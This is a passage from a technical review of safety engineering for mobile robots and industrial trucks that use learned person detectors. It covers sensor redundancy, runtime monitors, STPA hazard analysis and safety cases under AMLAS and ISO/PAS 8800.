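The channels are less likely to miss the same obstacle when they work in different ways. Jamie Bell's 2019 thesis, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, proposes such a design for a large orchard vehicle. Its risk assessment called for PL d or e, depending on how much time people would spend near the vehicle.

The lidar feeds a detector for high-visibility vests, a routine that stops the vehicle if enough points lie inside a set volume, and a neural network that classifies clusters of points. The vest detector and the volume check are simple enough to run on a microcontroller. The cameras feed a network that marks people in the image, and stereo vision measures their distance. Stereo vision fails if leaves or water cover one lens, so another routine checks a single image for people who overlap the drivable ground. A safety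 controller compares the channels and can stop the vehicle.

The vest detector was the most reliable channel, and it has no learned component. It detects the unusually strong echoes from reflective strips. In recorded data, it found every vest within 4 m, while the vehicle needed at most 1.4 m to stop. It triggered a stop in all 50 live attempts and gave no false detections in more than 20,000 lidar frames from an orchard. A warehouse would be harder, because reflective tape on racks and the reflectors that some AGVs use to navigate also return strong echoes.

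The vest detector has different weaknesses from a network. Posture matters little as long as the strips are visible, but the detector cannot find a person without a vest. If another channel detects someone within 4 m and the vest detector does not, the controller stops the vehicle because the person may not be wearing a vest.

Bell tested individual channels but not the complete system, and one result shows why multiplying test scores is risky. A camera network that classified images by whether someone was in the vehicle's path was 99.4% accurate on its test set. In an orchard, it detected people standing outside the path in only 2 of 300 images, and Bell left it out of the recommended design. He also suggests running the remaining networks on different software libraries, which protects against a bug in one library. But if both networks were trained mainly on pictures of standing people,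 both may miss someone who is crouching.

### What defeats a camera and a lidar together

Published rates of joint misses on industrial trucks are hard to find, so the table is based on how the sensors work and on the failures described earlier.

| Condition | Effect on the camera | Effect on the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| A rack or load blocks the view | No image of the person | No echo from the person |
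| Dust, steam or fog | Low contrast | Echoes from the particles and weaker ones from the person |
| Condensation after leaving a cold store | Blurred images | The wet window scatters the beam |
| Black clothing in dim light | The person blends into the background | Weak echo |
| A reflective vest at night | Bright strips can break up the human shape | Glare can distort or hide nearby points |
| A crouching person | The network may not recognize the shape | A network trained on standing people may not either |
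| A knock to a shared bracket | Wrong position | Wrong position |

The table leaves out darkness alone because it does not affect a lidar, which is a good reason to pair a lidar with a camera. Radar would help in dust and fog, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding both radar and lidar to their cameras.

Blocked views are probably the most important problem in a warehouse, and changing the type of sensor does little to solve them. A rack that hides a worker from the truck's camera usually hides the worker from its lidar too. Cameras mounted on the building, as in NVIDIA's design, can see around corners, but the truck then depends on a data link, and its designer has to decide what happens when the link fails.

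Posture is easier to deal with, because a lidar routine that stops for any cluster of points in the path does not need to recognize a crouching worker as a person. It therefore has fewer misses in common with a camera network than another learned detector would, but it also stops for boxes.

### What voting costs in false stops

Every channel that can stop the truck can also stop it when no one is there. Suppose that each channel misses one encounter in 1,000 and falsely reports a person on 1% of trips down an empty aisle. For the false stops in the table, suppose also that false reports are independent.

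| When the truck stops | Encounters missed, if misses are independent | Encounters missed, if a tenth of misses affect every channel | Empty trips with a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports a person | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1% |
| Either of two channels does | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 2% |
| Both of two channels do | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.01% |
| Any of three channels does | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 3% |
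| At least two of three channels do | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.03% |

If three channels miss people independently, a majority vote misses about 3,000 times as many people as a rule that stops the vehicle when any channel reports a person. If a tenth of the misses are shared, the two rules miss almost the same number of people, and the majority vote causes a hundredth as many false stops. A designer who has measured the shared misses could reasonably choose the majority vote. Its advantage in false stops shrinks if false reports also share causes, as when a coat on a hook looks like a person to every network.

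One of the three networks that Bermuth and colleagues tested found every person in the test images, but 11% of its detections matched nobody. If the robot had to stop whenever the three networks disagreed on the number of people or the positions of their joints, it would have stopped in 21% of the images. The researchers expect these stops to cluster where the cameras have a poor view, so the robot would stand still for as long as a worker stayed there.

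They also tried treating every position that any network reported as occupied. This avoided an automatic stop whenever the networks disagreed, but about 12% of the reported joints were more than half a metre from any real one, so the robot would have kept clear of empty space. All three networks used the same cameras, so using several networks introduced disagreement without protecting against a blocked view or a dirty lens.

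## Monitors that slow or stop the vehicle when perception is in doubt

A dirty or fogged lens can cause every network that uses the camera to fail. Software can often detect the dirt or fog itself, so the truck can slow down before anyone steps into its path. A component that does this is called a runtime monitor. It checks whether the detector's reports can be trusted, whereas a second detector looks for people. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the camera is fogged, even if the aisle is empty, but it has no reason to respond to a worker in full view of a clean camera.

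Some developers use the word "monitor" for what is really a detector. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a "safety monitor" used around a robot cell in a factory. A neural network estimates from point clouds how much of an inner and an outer zone is occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied, and slows to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone is occupied. If the network failed to detect a worker, the robot would neither slow nor stop.

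### Signs that perception has become unreliable

The most studied warning sign is out-of-distribution input, which is sensor data unlike the detector's training data. A truck's first trip into a cold store could produce it. Thumm and colleagues' safety margins have a similar limit, since they hold only for movements like those in their recordings. Drift is slower: the images change over weeks as lamps age or packaging changes, although no single image looks unusual.

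A sensor's condition can also indicate that perception is in doubt. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), which deals with navigation in dust and smoke, combines twelve measures of a lidar's condition, including the age of the latest scan, the strength of the echoes and the distance between the positions that lidar and radar each calculate. The last is a form of disagreement between sensors, which a monitor treats as evidence that one of them is wrong, whereas voting uses it to decide whether somebody is there.

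Simple health checks can miss serious problems. *AVD* (2026), a study of a remotely driven wheelchair, measured the share of forward lidar readings that returned a valid distance. This share fell to 77% of its value in clear conditions when the lidar's window was partly blocked, but only to 93% in dust and 96% in mist. An alarm set at 90% would therefore detect the blocked window but miss the dust and mist. A valid reading may also come from a dust particle instead of the person behind it.

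Delay is easier to measure, because software can timestamp each image and check its age when the detector's result arrives. The monitor also needs a planned response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the assumption behind it, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who may clear the alarm. For a dirty lens, the signal might be low contrast for half a second. The vehicle might then slow to 0.5 m/s within two seconds, and a technician might clear the alarm after cleaning the lens.

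### How a score for unfamiliar images works

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple out-of-distribution score for software that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values and set limits that cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor calculates the same four properties and rejects an image if any falls outside its limits.

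For a truck, the brightness limits might be 90 and 170 on a scale from 0 to 255. An image from an unlit trailer, with a brightness of 40, would fail the check before the detector processed it.

If each property excludes 1% of ordinary images and the four vary independently, the monitor rejects about 4% of them. At 25 images a second, that is about one false alarm a second. A truck can't brake for each of these, so the monitor might wait until most images in the last half second have failed. At 2.0 m/s, the truck travels another metre in that time.

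The researchers also tested the score on deliberately degraded images. With mild random noise, the monitor rejected nearly every image, although the runway detector was still correct on about two-thirds of them. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. This blur, which resembles condensation on a lens, left most images within the limits for all four properties.

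### Amazon's hazard analysis

Negri (2026) proposed a monitor for warehouse AMRs in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Negri heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics and presented the design at an MIT workshop in March 2026. Negri argued there that conventional safety standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour in advance, list its possible faults and validate it once, and that none of these assumptions holds for a million robots with learned perception.

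The analysis uses STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which treats accidents as failures of control. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), older methods look for accidents that begin with a failed component, while STPA also finds unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. STPA therefore suits learned detectors, which can miss people even when nothing has malfunctioned.

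Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, sets out four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what information it gets back. Next, they examine each command for four kinds of error: it is missing, it is given when it causes a hazard, its timing or order is wrong, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they work out how each error could arise. Often the cause is that the controller's process model, its internal picture of the situation, does not match reality.

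Negri applied these steps to an AMR that travels at up to 2.0 m/s among people, around the clock. Before the monitor is added, the robot has a simple proximity check that can only allow normal driving or trigger an emergency stop. The human operator receives periodic logs. The analysis found nine unsafe control actions:

| Command | Error | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Missing | A person is within braking distance, but perception has a gap or the input is unfamiliar |
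| Stop | Too late | A person is within braking distance, and perception takes 150 ms because the fleet is overloaded |
| Stop | Lasts too long | Perception misclassifies an object, and nobody is there |
| Resume driving | Too early | The detector's confidence has recovered, but a person is still 0.8 m away |
| Slow down | Missing | A person is within 2 m, and the controller has no rule linking speed to distance |
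| Slow down | Inadequate | A person is within 2 m, and the robot slows to 1.5 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s |
| Change route | Missing | An outdated map leads the robot into a restricted zone |
| Update the robot's picture of its surroundings | Too late | The robot's estimate of its own position is off by more than 0.2 m |
| Update the robot's picture of its surroundings | Wrong | The input is unfamiliar, and perception reports wrong labels with high confidence |

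### How the errors could arise

Negri describes nine causal scenarios. Their figures are assumptions for the analysis, not measurements from Amazon's robots.

In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the lidar's view for 67 ms, and a person enters the hidden area. The blockage lasts two scans at 30 scans a second. The AMR travels only 0.13 m in that time, which a normal safety margin could absorb. But a robot 1 m long, moving at 2.0 m/s, would hide someone standing just behind it for about half a second. A monitor may not detect a fault, because the lidar is working properly and passing robots are routine. A rule that treats hidden floor as possibly occupied, and slows the AMR near it, would address the problem more directly.

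In another scenario, workers wear yellow vests that were absent from the training data. A score for whole images would probably not detect them. A vest covering 0.5% of an image can change the average brightness by at most 0.5% of the full scale, far less than the difference between two aisles. To detect the vest, a monitor has to score smaller parts of the image or use the detector's internal calculations.

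In one drift scenario, the lighting gradually changes from a neutral to a cooler white, from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin. Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, so errors become more than four times as common. A monitor that compared each day's images with the previous day's would never raise an alarm. The monitor needs a fixed reference, such as the colours in the training images. Staff could also check a sample of 200 recorded images a week by hand, and would expect to find about 4 errors at the start and 17 after three months.

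Delay rises from 22 to 180 ms in a scenario where 50 AMRs share a zone designed for 20. At 2.0 m/s, the extra 158 ms adds 0.32 m to the stopping distance. Negri does not explain why a larger fleet would slow the robots' onboard computers, but the computers might have more moving objects to process. In a related scenario, 15 people and eight AMRs in one place bring the total delay to 116 ms, although every component meets its own specification.

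The remaining scenarios concern a lidar whose signal weakens without an alarm, radio interference that blocks an emergency stop, a stack of pallets that someone has moved, and a drifting motion sensor. The last two give the robot a wrong estimate of its position.

### A supervisor with graduated responses

Negri proposes a "Runtime Safety Supervisor" between the human operator and the navigation software. One part monitors unfamiliar input, drift, delay and sensor health. Another predicts how the situation will develop in the next few moments. A decision engine then changes the robot's operating mode, reduces its speed or triggers an emergency stop. The presentation refers to four levels of response, probably counting normal driving as one.

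Slowing is useful because doubt about perception is often temporary. With the brakes assumed in the earlier example, a truck needs 1.73 m to stop from 2.0 m/s but only 0.18 m from 0.5 m/s. At the lower speed, a certified scanner with a short protective field could stop the truck in time even if the camera were unreliable. However, Negri's presentation describes only the proximity check and no separate certified scanner.

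The design also limits speed near people, to 1.0 m/s within 2 m and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The truck in the example needs 1.4 m to slow from 2.0 to 1.0 m/s, so it would have to detect a stationary person from at least 3.4 m away to obey the first limit. These limits have no effect if the detector never reports the person, a problem Taiwo and Ekechi point out for stop rules.

The supervisor has to satisfy eight requirements:

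| Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Order a stop within 100 ms of detecting a person within braking distance in 95% of cases, and always within 150 ms | 0.2 to 0.3 m of travel at 2.0 m/s before the brakes receive the order |
| Detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios | 1,000 missed hazards |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds of unfamiliar input, drift or sensor degradation | 2.5 m of travel if the speed falls evenly from 2.0 m/s |
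| Keep detecting people in at least 99% of cases where one sensor fails | One sensor failure in 100 that leaves people undetected |
| Make at least 95% of interventions effective, with new hazards in under 2% | One ineffective intervention in 20 |
| Confirm safety commands within 10 ms, resend up to three times and deliver all within 50 ms | Nothing in principle, but interference lasting longer than 50 ms would block every attempt |
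| Keep the position error below 0.2 m in 99% of measurements | Larger errors 1% of the time |
| Investigate within 24 hours if a safety indicator worsens by more than 5% | Smaller declines without an investigation |

The last requirement offers little protection against drift. If accuracy fell from 98.2% to 93.5%, the error rate would more than triple, but the decline would be too small to require an investigation.

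The supervisor is also supposed to calculate in real time the share of hazards detected. As in a fleet test, this requires a record independent of the detector, and staff would need much longer than real time to review recordings.

According to the presentation, the existing robot already meets the first two requirements, so the supervisor is not meant to improve either. The claim about the first requirement contradicts the analysis, in which the existing robot's delay reaches 116 ms in a crowd and 180 ms in an overloaded zone.

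In March 2026, the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress. Amazon had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with 10 AMRs or a six-month trial with 120. It does not appear to have published results from either since, so the percentages are still targets without public evidence to support them.

### What a 98% target leaves for other layers

A detector that catches 98% of hazards misses one in 50. If each scenario stands for one encounter with a person, and an AMR meets ten people an hour, the detector misses one person every five hours. To meet the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the other layers would have to catch all but one in 200,000 of these misses.

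The supervisor could not achieve that under its own targets. Even if it detected every miss, interventions that are 95% effective would leave 0.01 failures an hour, 10,000 times the limit. The comparison may be too harsh, because the 50,000 scenarios may be harder than ordinary encounters and include hazards other than people. But the gap is so large that the design still needs an independent way to detect people, such as a safety scanner, that works in the situations where the detector fails.

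The planned trials could check the 98% target but not the PL d limit. Ten AMRs running round the clock for 30 days would accumulate 7,200 hours and, at ten encounters an hour, 72,000 encounters. At a 98% detection rate, they would miss about 1,440 of these, enough to estimate the rate precisely. The longer trial would accumulate about 530,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, it could show only that the dangerous failure rate is below 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, which is in the band for PL b.

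### When the detector is confidently wrong

A monitor helps only if something it measures changes when the detector fails. If the detector misses a worker kneeling in good light in front of a familiar rack, the image as a whole may look ordinary, so a monitor that uses an out-of-distribution score would not trigger.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested methods for flagging everyday photographs in which a common detector, YOLOv8, had missed a person. One of their comparison methods stores the detector's internal features for the training images, measures the distance from a new image to the fifth most similar training image, and treats a large distance as a warning. They measured how often such a method rates an image with a missed person as more suspicious than one in which the detector found everybody. Guessing would achieve 50%, and three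 standard out-of-distribution methods achieved between 52.5% and 54.3%.

Dario and colleagues got similar results on images without added degradation, where their detector was wrong on 20% of images. The table converts their figures into shares of the images the detector got wrong and of those it got right. They tested the four-property score, a check that the aircraft was within its permitted approach path, and a monitor that looks for unusual values in the detector's last layer.

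| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach-path check | 23% | 20% |
| Four-property score | 20% | 19% |
| Last-layer monitor | 20% | 8% |
| Approach-path check and last-layer monitor | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The four-property score did about as well as a monitor that rejected a fifth of all images at random would. The last-layer monitor was clearly better, but all three monitors together still missed half the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

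Zimmermann and colleagues improved on these scores by training a monitor on the detector's actual misses. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training makes the two descriptions similar when the detector finds everyone and different when it misses someone. The monitor rejects an image if the two differ too much. It ranked images correctly 92.9% of the time, and with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector's recall in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. This cut the miss rate by 57%, although some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, where the detector is more likely to miss someone.

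The improvement was much smaller in rain, snow and fog, where misses fell by 16%. The detector still missed 29% of people in images that the monitor accepted. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this causes. They suggest running the monitor on only some of the images in a video.

The monitor's own model can also be overconfident. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes a monitor that compares a robot's data with a learned model of the robot. On data from a mobile robot, the monitor classed 51% of cases as unfamiliar and 49% as familiar. It was confident in every case, but less accurate than on other data in the study.

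### Caught failures and needless stops

Miss and false-alarm rates are hard to find for monitors that check person detection on working AMRs. The closest recent figures come from monitors that detect when a robot's task is going wrong. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested such a monitor on a robot that packs reels, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested several on a robot arm. *MOON* (2026) monitored simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) looked for abnormal motion in simulated robots, including a wheeled one.

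| Robot | Failures or anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Packing robot | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials |
| Robot arm, stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successful attempts |
| Robot arm, cup task | 8 of 14 | 1 |
| Simulated navigation | 56% | 13% of successful runs |
| Simulated wheeled robot | Over 99% | 1% on flat ground, up to 7% on rough ground |

The trials on real robots are small. Zero false alarms in 40 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7% per trial, at 95% confidence. The packing robot's monitor took about 0.2 seconds per check, and a truck moving at 2.0 m/s would travel 0.4 m in that time.

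The robot arm's monitor caught all six failures involving the second cup but none of the four involving the first, because those four attempts ended before the arm reached any state the monitor had learned to recognize. A detector has the same weakness with unfamiliar postures.

Thresholds are also less reliable outside the conditions in which engineers set them. The navigation monitor's threshold, set for 10% false alarms on scenes from its training buildings, produced 13% in new buildings. The threshold for the simulated wheeled robot met its 1% target on flat ground but not on rough ground. A similar change is likely when a truck moves from a smooth warehouse to a yard.

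Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the detector seldom fails. Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000, and a monitor catches 80% of the misses but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other encounters. Over 1,000 encounters, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms and 0.8 justified ones, or about one justified alarm in 60. *RESCUE* (2026) examined this problem in robots that a neural network controls directly, comparing outcomes with and without an intervention at many points in 1,562 runs. Some monitors that predicted failures well still did more harm than good once the researchers counted false alarms, timing and the drawbacks of intervening.

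The time lost to false alarms depends on how the truck responds. If a truck has 36 false alarms an hour and slows to 0.5 m/s for five seconds each time, it loses a little over two minutes of driving. If each alarm stops the truck for a minute until a worker confirms the way is clear, it loses 36 minutes. A designer can therefore set a sensitive threshold for slowing and a stricter one for stopping.

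*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) uses a similar sequence, with modes for normal driving, warning, braking and a "safe return". If the robot brakes because it is too close to its safety boundary or its position estimate is faulty, it then goes to a fixed inspection site instead of resuming its task. This prevents the early restart in Negri's analysis, where the detector's confidence recovers while a person is still 0.8 m away. However, the robot still has to perceive its surroundings on the way to the site.

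Slowing also reduces the harm from a missed obstacle, as it does during muting, because a truck at 0.5 m/s has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 2.0 m/s.

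## Building the argument that the stop is reliable

A site's operators may have a certificate for their scanners, test scores for a learned detector, brake measurements and a monitor's false-alarm rate, and still not know whether their trucks will stop for people. They also need an assurance case, which is a written explanation of why these results, taken together, are enough. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, quotes a definition of an assurance case as an "auditable artifact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence in a given context. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

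A test report records what happened in a test, such as a truck stopping in all 59 trials. A certificate records that a testing body found a product to meet a particular standard, within a stated scope. Both can be evidence in an assurance case, but neither establishes whether 59 stops on a dry floor are enough for a site where the floor is often wet. The University of York guidance on camera sensing around fixed robots shows that good results can fall well short of a safety case. The developers tested a network on thousands of images and report that it found the operator and the robot with high confidence, but they warn against relying on it as the only safety system.

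### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue that "this truck stops before touching any person standing in its path at this site". The truck is an AMR that travels at 2.0 m/s, and a learned camera detector triggers the stop.

In this wording, "standing" could mean upright or merely not moving. Here it means stationary, the term ISO 3691-4 uses, which includes someone kneeling or lying still. "Any" cannot literally mean that the truck never fails, so the manufacturer also has to state a tolerable rate of misses.

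| Part | Claim | Evidence that would support it | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The site stays within written limits for light, floor, loads and people's movements | Measurements over several weeks and all shifts | Low sun shines through an open dock door |
| Detection | Misses of people 2.5 m ahead stay within the tolerable rate | Staged encounters with varied postures, clothing and loads | The detector misses one kind of person in every image |
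| Delay | The brakes act within 0.5 s of the first image of a person at 2.5 m | Timed stops with the truck's own computer fully loaded | Processing slows down when many people are in view |
| Braking | The truck slows by at least 1.5 m/s² | Measured stops with the heaviest load, worn brakes and a dusty floor | A customer loads the truck beyond its limit |
| Monitoring | The truck slows or stops when its images become unreliable | Trials with a dirty lens, frozen images and late data | The detector fails while everything the monitor measures looks normal |
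| Change control | Staff recheck the affected claims after every change to the site, truck or software | Change records, version checks and audits | The night shift moves a rack and tells nobody |

The main claim depends on the truck's total stopping distance. The truck travels 1.0 m in 0.5 s and needs another 1.33 m to brake, so it stops after 2.33 m with 0.17 m to spare. If dust on the floor cuts the deceleration to 1.2 m/s², the truck needs 2.67 m to stop and hits the person at about 0.6 m/s. The main claim would then be false even though all the detector's test results were still correct.

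Salay and colleagues found that proposed safety cases for perception often lacked this link between what the vehicle must do and how well its detector must perform. Without it, a high detection score does not show whether the vehicle will stop reliably.

The claims can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Huemer and colleagues' forklift calculates when to warn of a collision from the object's predicted movement, the forklift's speed and deceleration characteristics, and a minimum safety distance. If the software is set for stronger brakes than the forklift has, the warning comes too late and the stop is longer than planned.

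All six claims have to hold. If an assessor is 95% confident in each and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 74% confident in all six. More evidence for a claim that is already strong, such as braking, helps little if the evidence on detection is weak.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Kurzidem and colleagues published one entry from the operating conditions for their person detector at Fraunhofer. The entry, on the speed of human movement, sets three limits: 1.6 m/s for walking, 2.0 m/s for arms and legs, and 2.0 m/s² for acceleration. It also states the assumption that these limits apply to everyone the safety function protects.

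The developers have to record people standing beside the truck's path and people just starting to move, as well as people walking steadily. A person accelerating at 2.0 m/s² takes 0.8 s to reach walking speed. If they set off towards the truck in the worked example just as its camera first captures them, they could cover 2.29 m before it stops, compared with 2.93 m for someone already walking. A person standing half a metre to the side of the path can step into it in 0.7 s, during which the truck travels 1.4 m.

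The limits also exclude anyone moving faster than 1.6 m/s, such as someone running to answer a phone, so tests within the limits provide no evidence about them. The site has to prevent running near the trucks, or the developers have to raise the limit and collect more data.

The Fraunhofer team groups its other entries under the environment (such as airborne particles, light and temperature), moving things (people, vehicles and the items people carry) and scenery (such as backgrounds and structures that hide people). It works through the entries when it collects data, and adds any missing condition that it finds affects the detector.

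A truck would need a longer list of operating conditions than Fraunhofer's fixed robot arm. The Fraunhofer team assumed that other measures would handle vibration, which is reasonable for ceiling-mounted cameras. A truck's cameras shake whenever its wheels cross a floor joint, so vibration belongs in both the operating conditions and the test data.

### Assessing the actual site

Because a manufacturer can't know where every customer will put their racks, the American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots divide the safety work among three parties. Under Part 1, the manufacturer designs the robot for a "specified operating environment" that it documents (ANSI, 2020). Part 2 covers complete systems and their applications, including AMRs fitted with conveyors, lifts or robot arms (ANSI, 2023). The integrator, the company that installs the system, has to assess the risks at the customer's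 facility under ISO 12100 or ANSI B11.0, two general standards for machine risk assessment, and reduce those risks to an acceptable level (The Robot Report).

At a blind corner, for example, the integrator would ask how often people step out, how badly the truck could hurt them and whether they could get out of its way. The integrator might then put up a barrier or, if people have to cross there, limit the truck to 1.0 m/s. At that speed, the truck in the worked example stops in 0.83 m instead of 2.33 m. Floor markings and training would come last, because they work only if people are attentive.

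Part 1 also assumes that the people who interact with the robots have had safety training, according to ANSI's summary. An untrained lorry driver who walks in from the loading dock breaks that assumption. The integrator has to keep such visitors out or show that the robots protect them too.

The assessment describes the site as it was on the day the integrator carried out the assessment. Part 3 is for the companies that use the robots and covers managing changes to both the application and the "current operating environment" (ANSI, 2026).

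Suppose staff move a rack, and the gap between its end and the truck's path shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4 m. A worker walking out from behind it at 1.6 m/s is now in view for 0.25 s before reaching the path, down from 0.75 s. A truck travelling at 2.0 m/s covers 1 m in the lost 0.5 s, so it has 1 m less in which to stop if the worker steps into its path and freezes. The speed limit at that corner may now be too high, even though the brakes and the detector have not changed.

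A written claim tree shows which evidence a change affects:

| Change | Claims to recheck | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff move a rack | Operating conditions, detection | New hidden areas and a new background |
| Electricians fit brighter or cooler lamps | Operating conditions, detection, monitoring | Images differ from those used to test the detector and set the alarm thresholds |
| A contractor coats the floor | Operating conditions, detection, braking | Different reflections and grip |
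| The manufacturer updates the detector | Detection, delay, monitoring | Different errors and processing time |

New lamps would not require another brake test, but they could invalidate thousands of staged encounters run under the old ones. The site would need to repeat at least a sample of those encounters, unless the earlier tests had already covered light of the new lamps' brightness and colour.

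### AMLAS, a method for the learned part

Engineers check conventional software against a detailed specification, but a learned detector doesn't have one. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method for building the safety case alongside the detector. The method has six stages, each producing evidence and a section of the argument. Developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its sub-claims, assumptions and evidence.

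*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network uses a camera image to classify whether the object is a pedestrian.

| AMLAS stage | What the developers do | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | State what the learned component must achieve within the whole system | Identified missed pedestrians and needless braking as the hazards to control |
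| 2. Requirements | Translate this into measurable performance and robustness | Allowed the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, among other limits |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect data for development, internal testing and final verification | Generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight different pedestrians |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and record the design choices | Trained a YOLOv5 detector and selected the version with the best average precision |
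| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on its training | Used 208,884 images, with three pedestrians the network had never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component within the complete system | Ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects |

In the third stage, the team turned operating conditions into data by combining them into scenarios. For a pedestrian crossing from the left, it combined four speeds, seven angles and ten distances into 280 scenarios. It did the same for a pedestrian crossing from the right and added 56 scenarios in which the pedestrian walked along the road. It then repeated all 616 scenarios with each of the eight pedestrians.

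The link to safety is often weakest at the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues give 93% accuracy in identifying people as an example requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted this figure for SMIRK and checked in simulation that the system worked with it, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injuries. AMLAS itself assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct, and this assumption has to be justified in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

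Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, updated the method and expanded its last stage. Developers now log all their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings in which the detector will run. For example, a truck's small computer may need a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, in which case the developers have to repeat the verification tests on that computer. The paper lists as open questions how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements and monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

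### Going round the loop with ISO/PAS 8800

Kurzidem and colleagues used a procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, because they found no detailed equivalent for industrial machinery. The procedure has five activities: setting safety requirements, collecting data, choosing a model, evaluating it and dealing with its weaknesses. Developers repeat these activities until they have enough evidence for a safety argument.

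The team began with the requirement that a forceful collision between the robot arm and a person be improbable. From this it derived the requirement that the network miss people at a "sufficiently low" rate within the operating conditions, with the limit for PL b as the threshold. During data collection, the team added examples of difficult situations that had too few. The evaluation then revealed the weaknesses described earlier, such as those with unusual poses. The team chose remedies, but testing them will take another round.

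Because tests can't cover every image, the procedure also specifies general properties the network should have. In one example from the paper, adding a tiny amount of noise to a clear image must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. A network with this property is less likely to stop detecting a worker because the image flickers, although it may still miss a crouching worker every time.

When a network fails a requirement, the developers can add data, change the sensors or the model, or renegotiate the requirement. Renegotiating is reasonable if the site slows the truck in return, but it can also be a way to lower the standard until the network passes. ISO/PAS 8800 guards against this by requiring developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if an AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in some conditions (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of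 PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*).

Hawkins also derives a requirement for a stop-sign detector from the number of signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, much as Pai did for taxiing aircraft. The detector must find a sign within 80 m in 95% of images. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, so readers cannot check the calculation.

Each round of the loop also makes the test data weaker evidence, because the developers use failures on that data to decide what to collect next. The final verification therefore needs people and scenes that the developers have not used before, as in the fifth stage of AMLAS.

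### What a published case could not support

Complete published safety cases for learned detectors on industrial trucks are hard to find. *The adoption of SACM to support the safety assurance* (2025) cites a 2024 safety case for object detection in a simulated smart factory. The German project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023). A later paper from the same setting, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), examines only the component that marks the track pixels in an image.

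SMIRK's case is unusually complete, and Borg and colleagues published the software, data and argument. They deliberately chose easy operating conditions: a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian moving in a straight line. Even so, the case does not support several claims a truck manufacturer would need.

In two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s after the pedestrian ran towards it from 20 m away. Both tests still counted as passes because the criterion was that the car started emergency braking, so a pass does not show that the car avoids pedestrians. The old European truck standard, EN 1525, had the same weakness.

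The example requirement in AMLAS was to identify a person in any pose, but the SMIRK team narrowed this to upright poses, which excludes people who are sitting or lying down. Partly hidden pedestrians were in scope, but the complete system missed 22% of them in the verification images.

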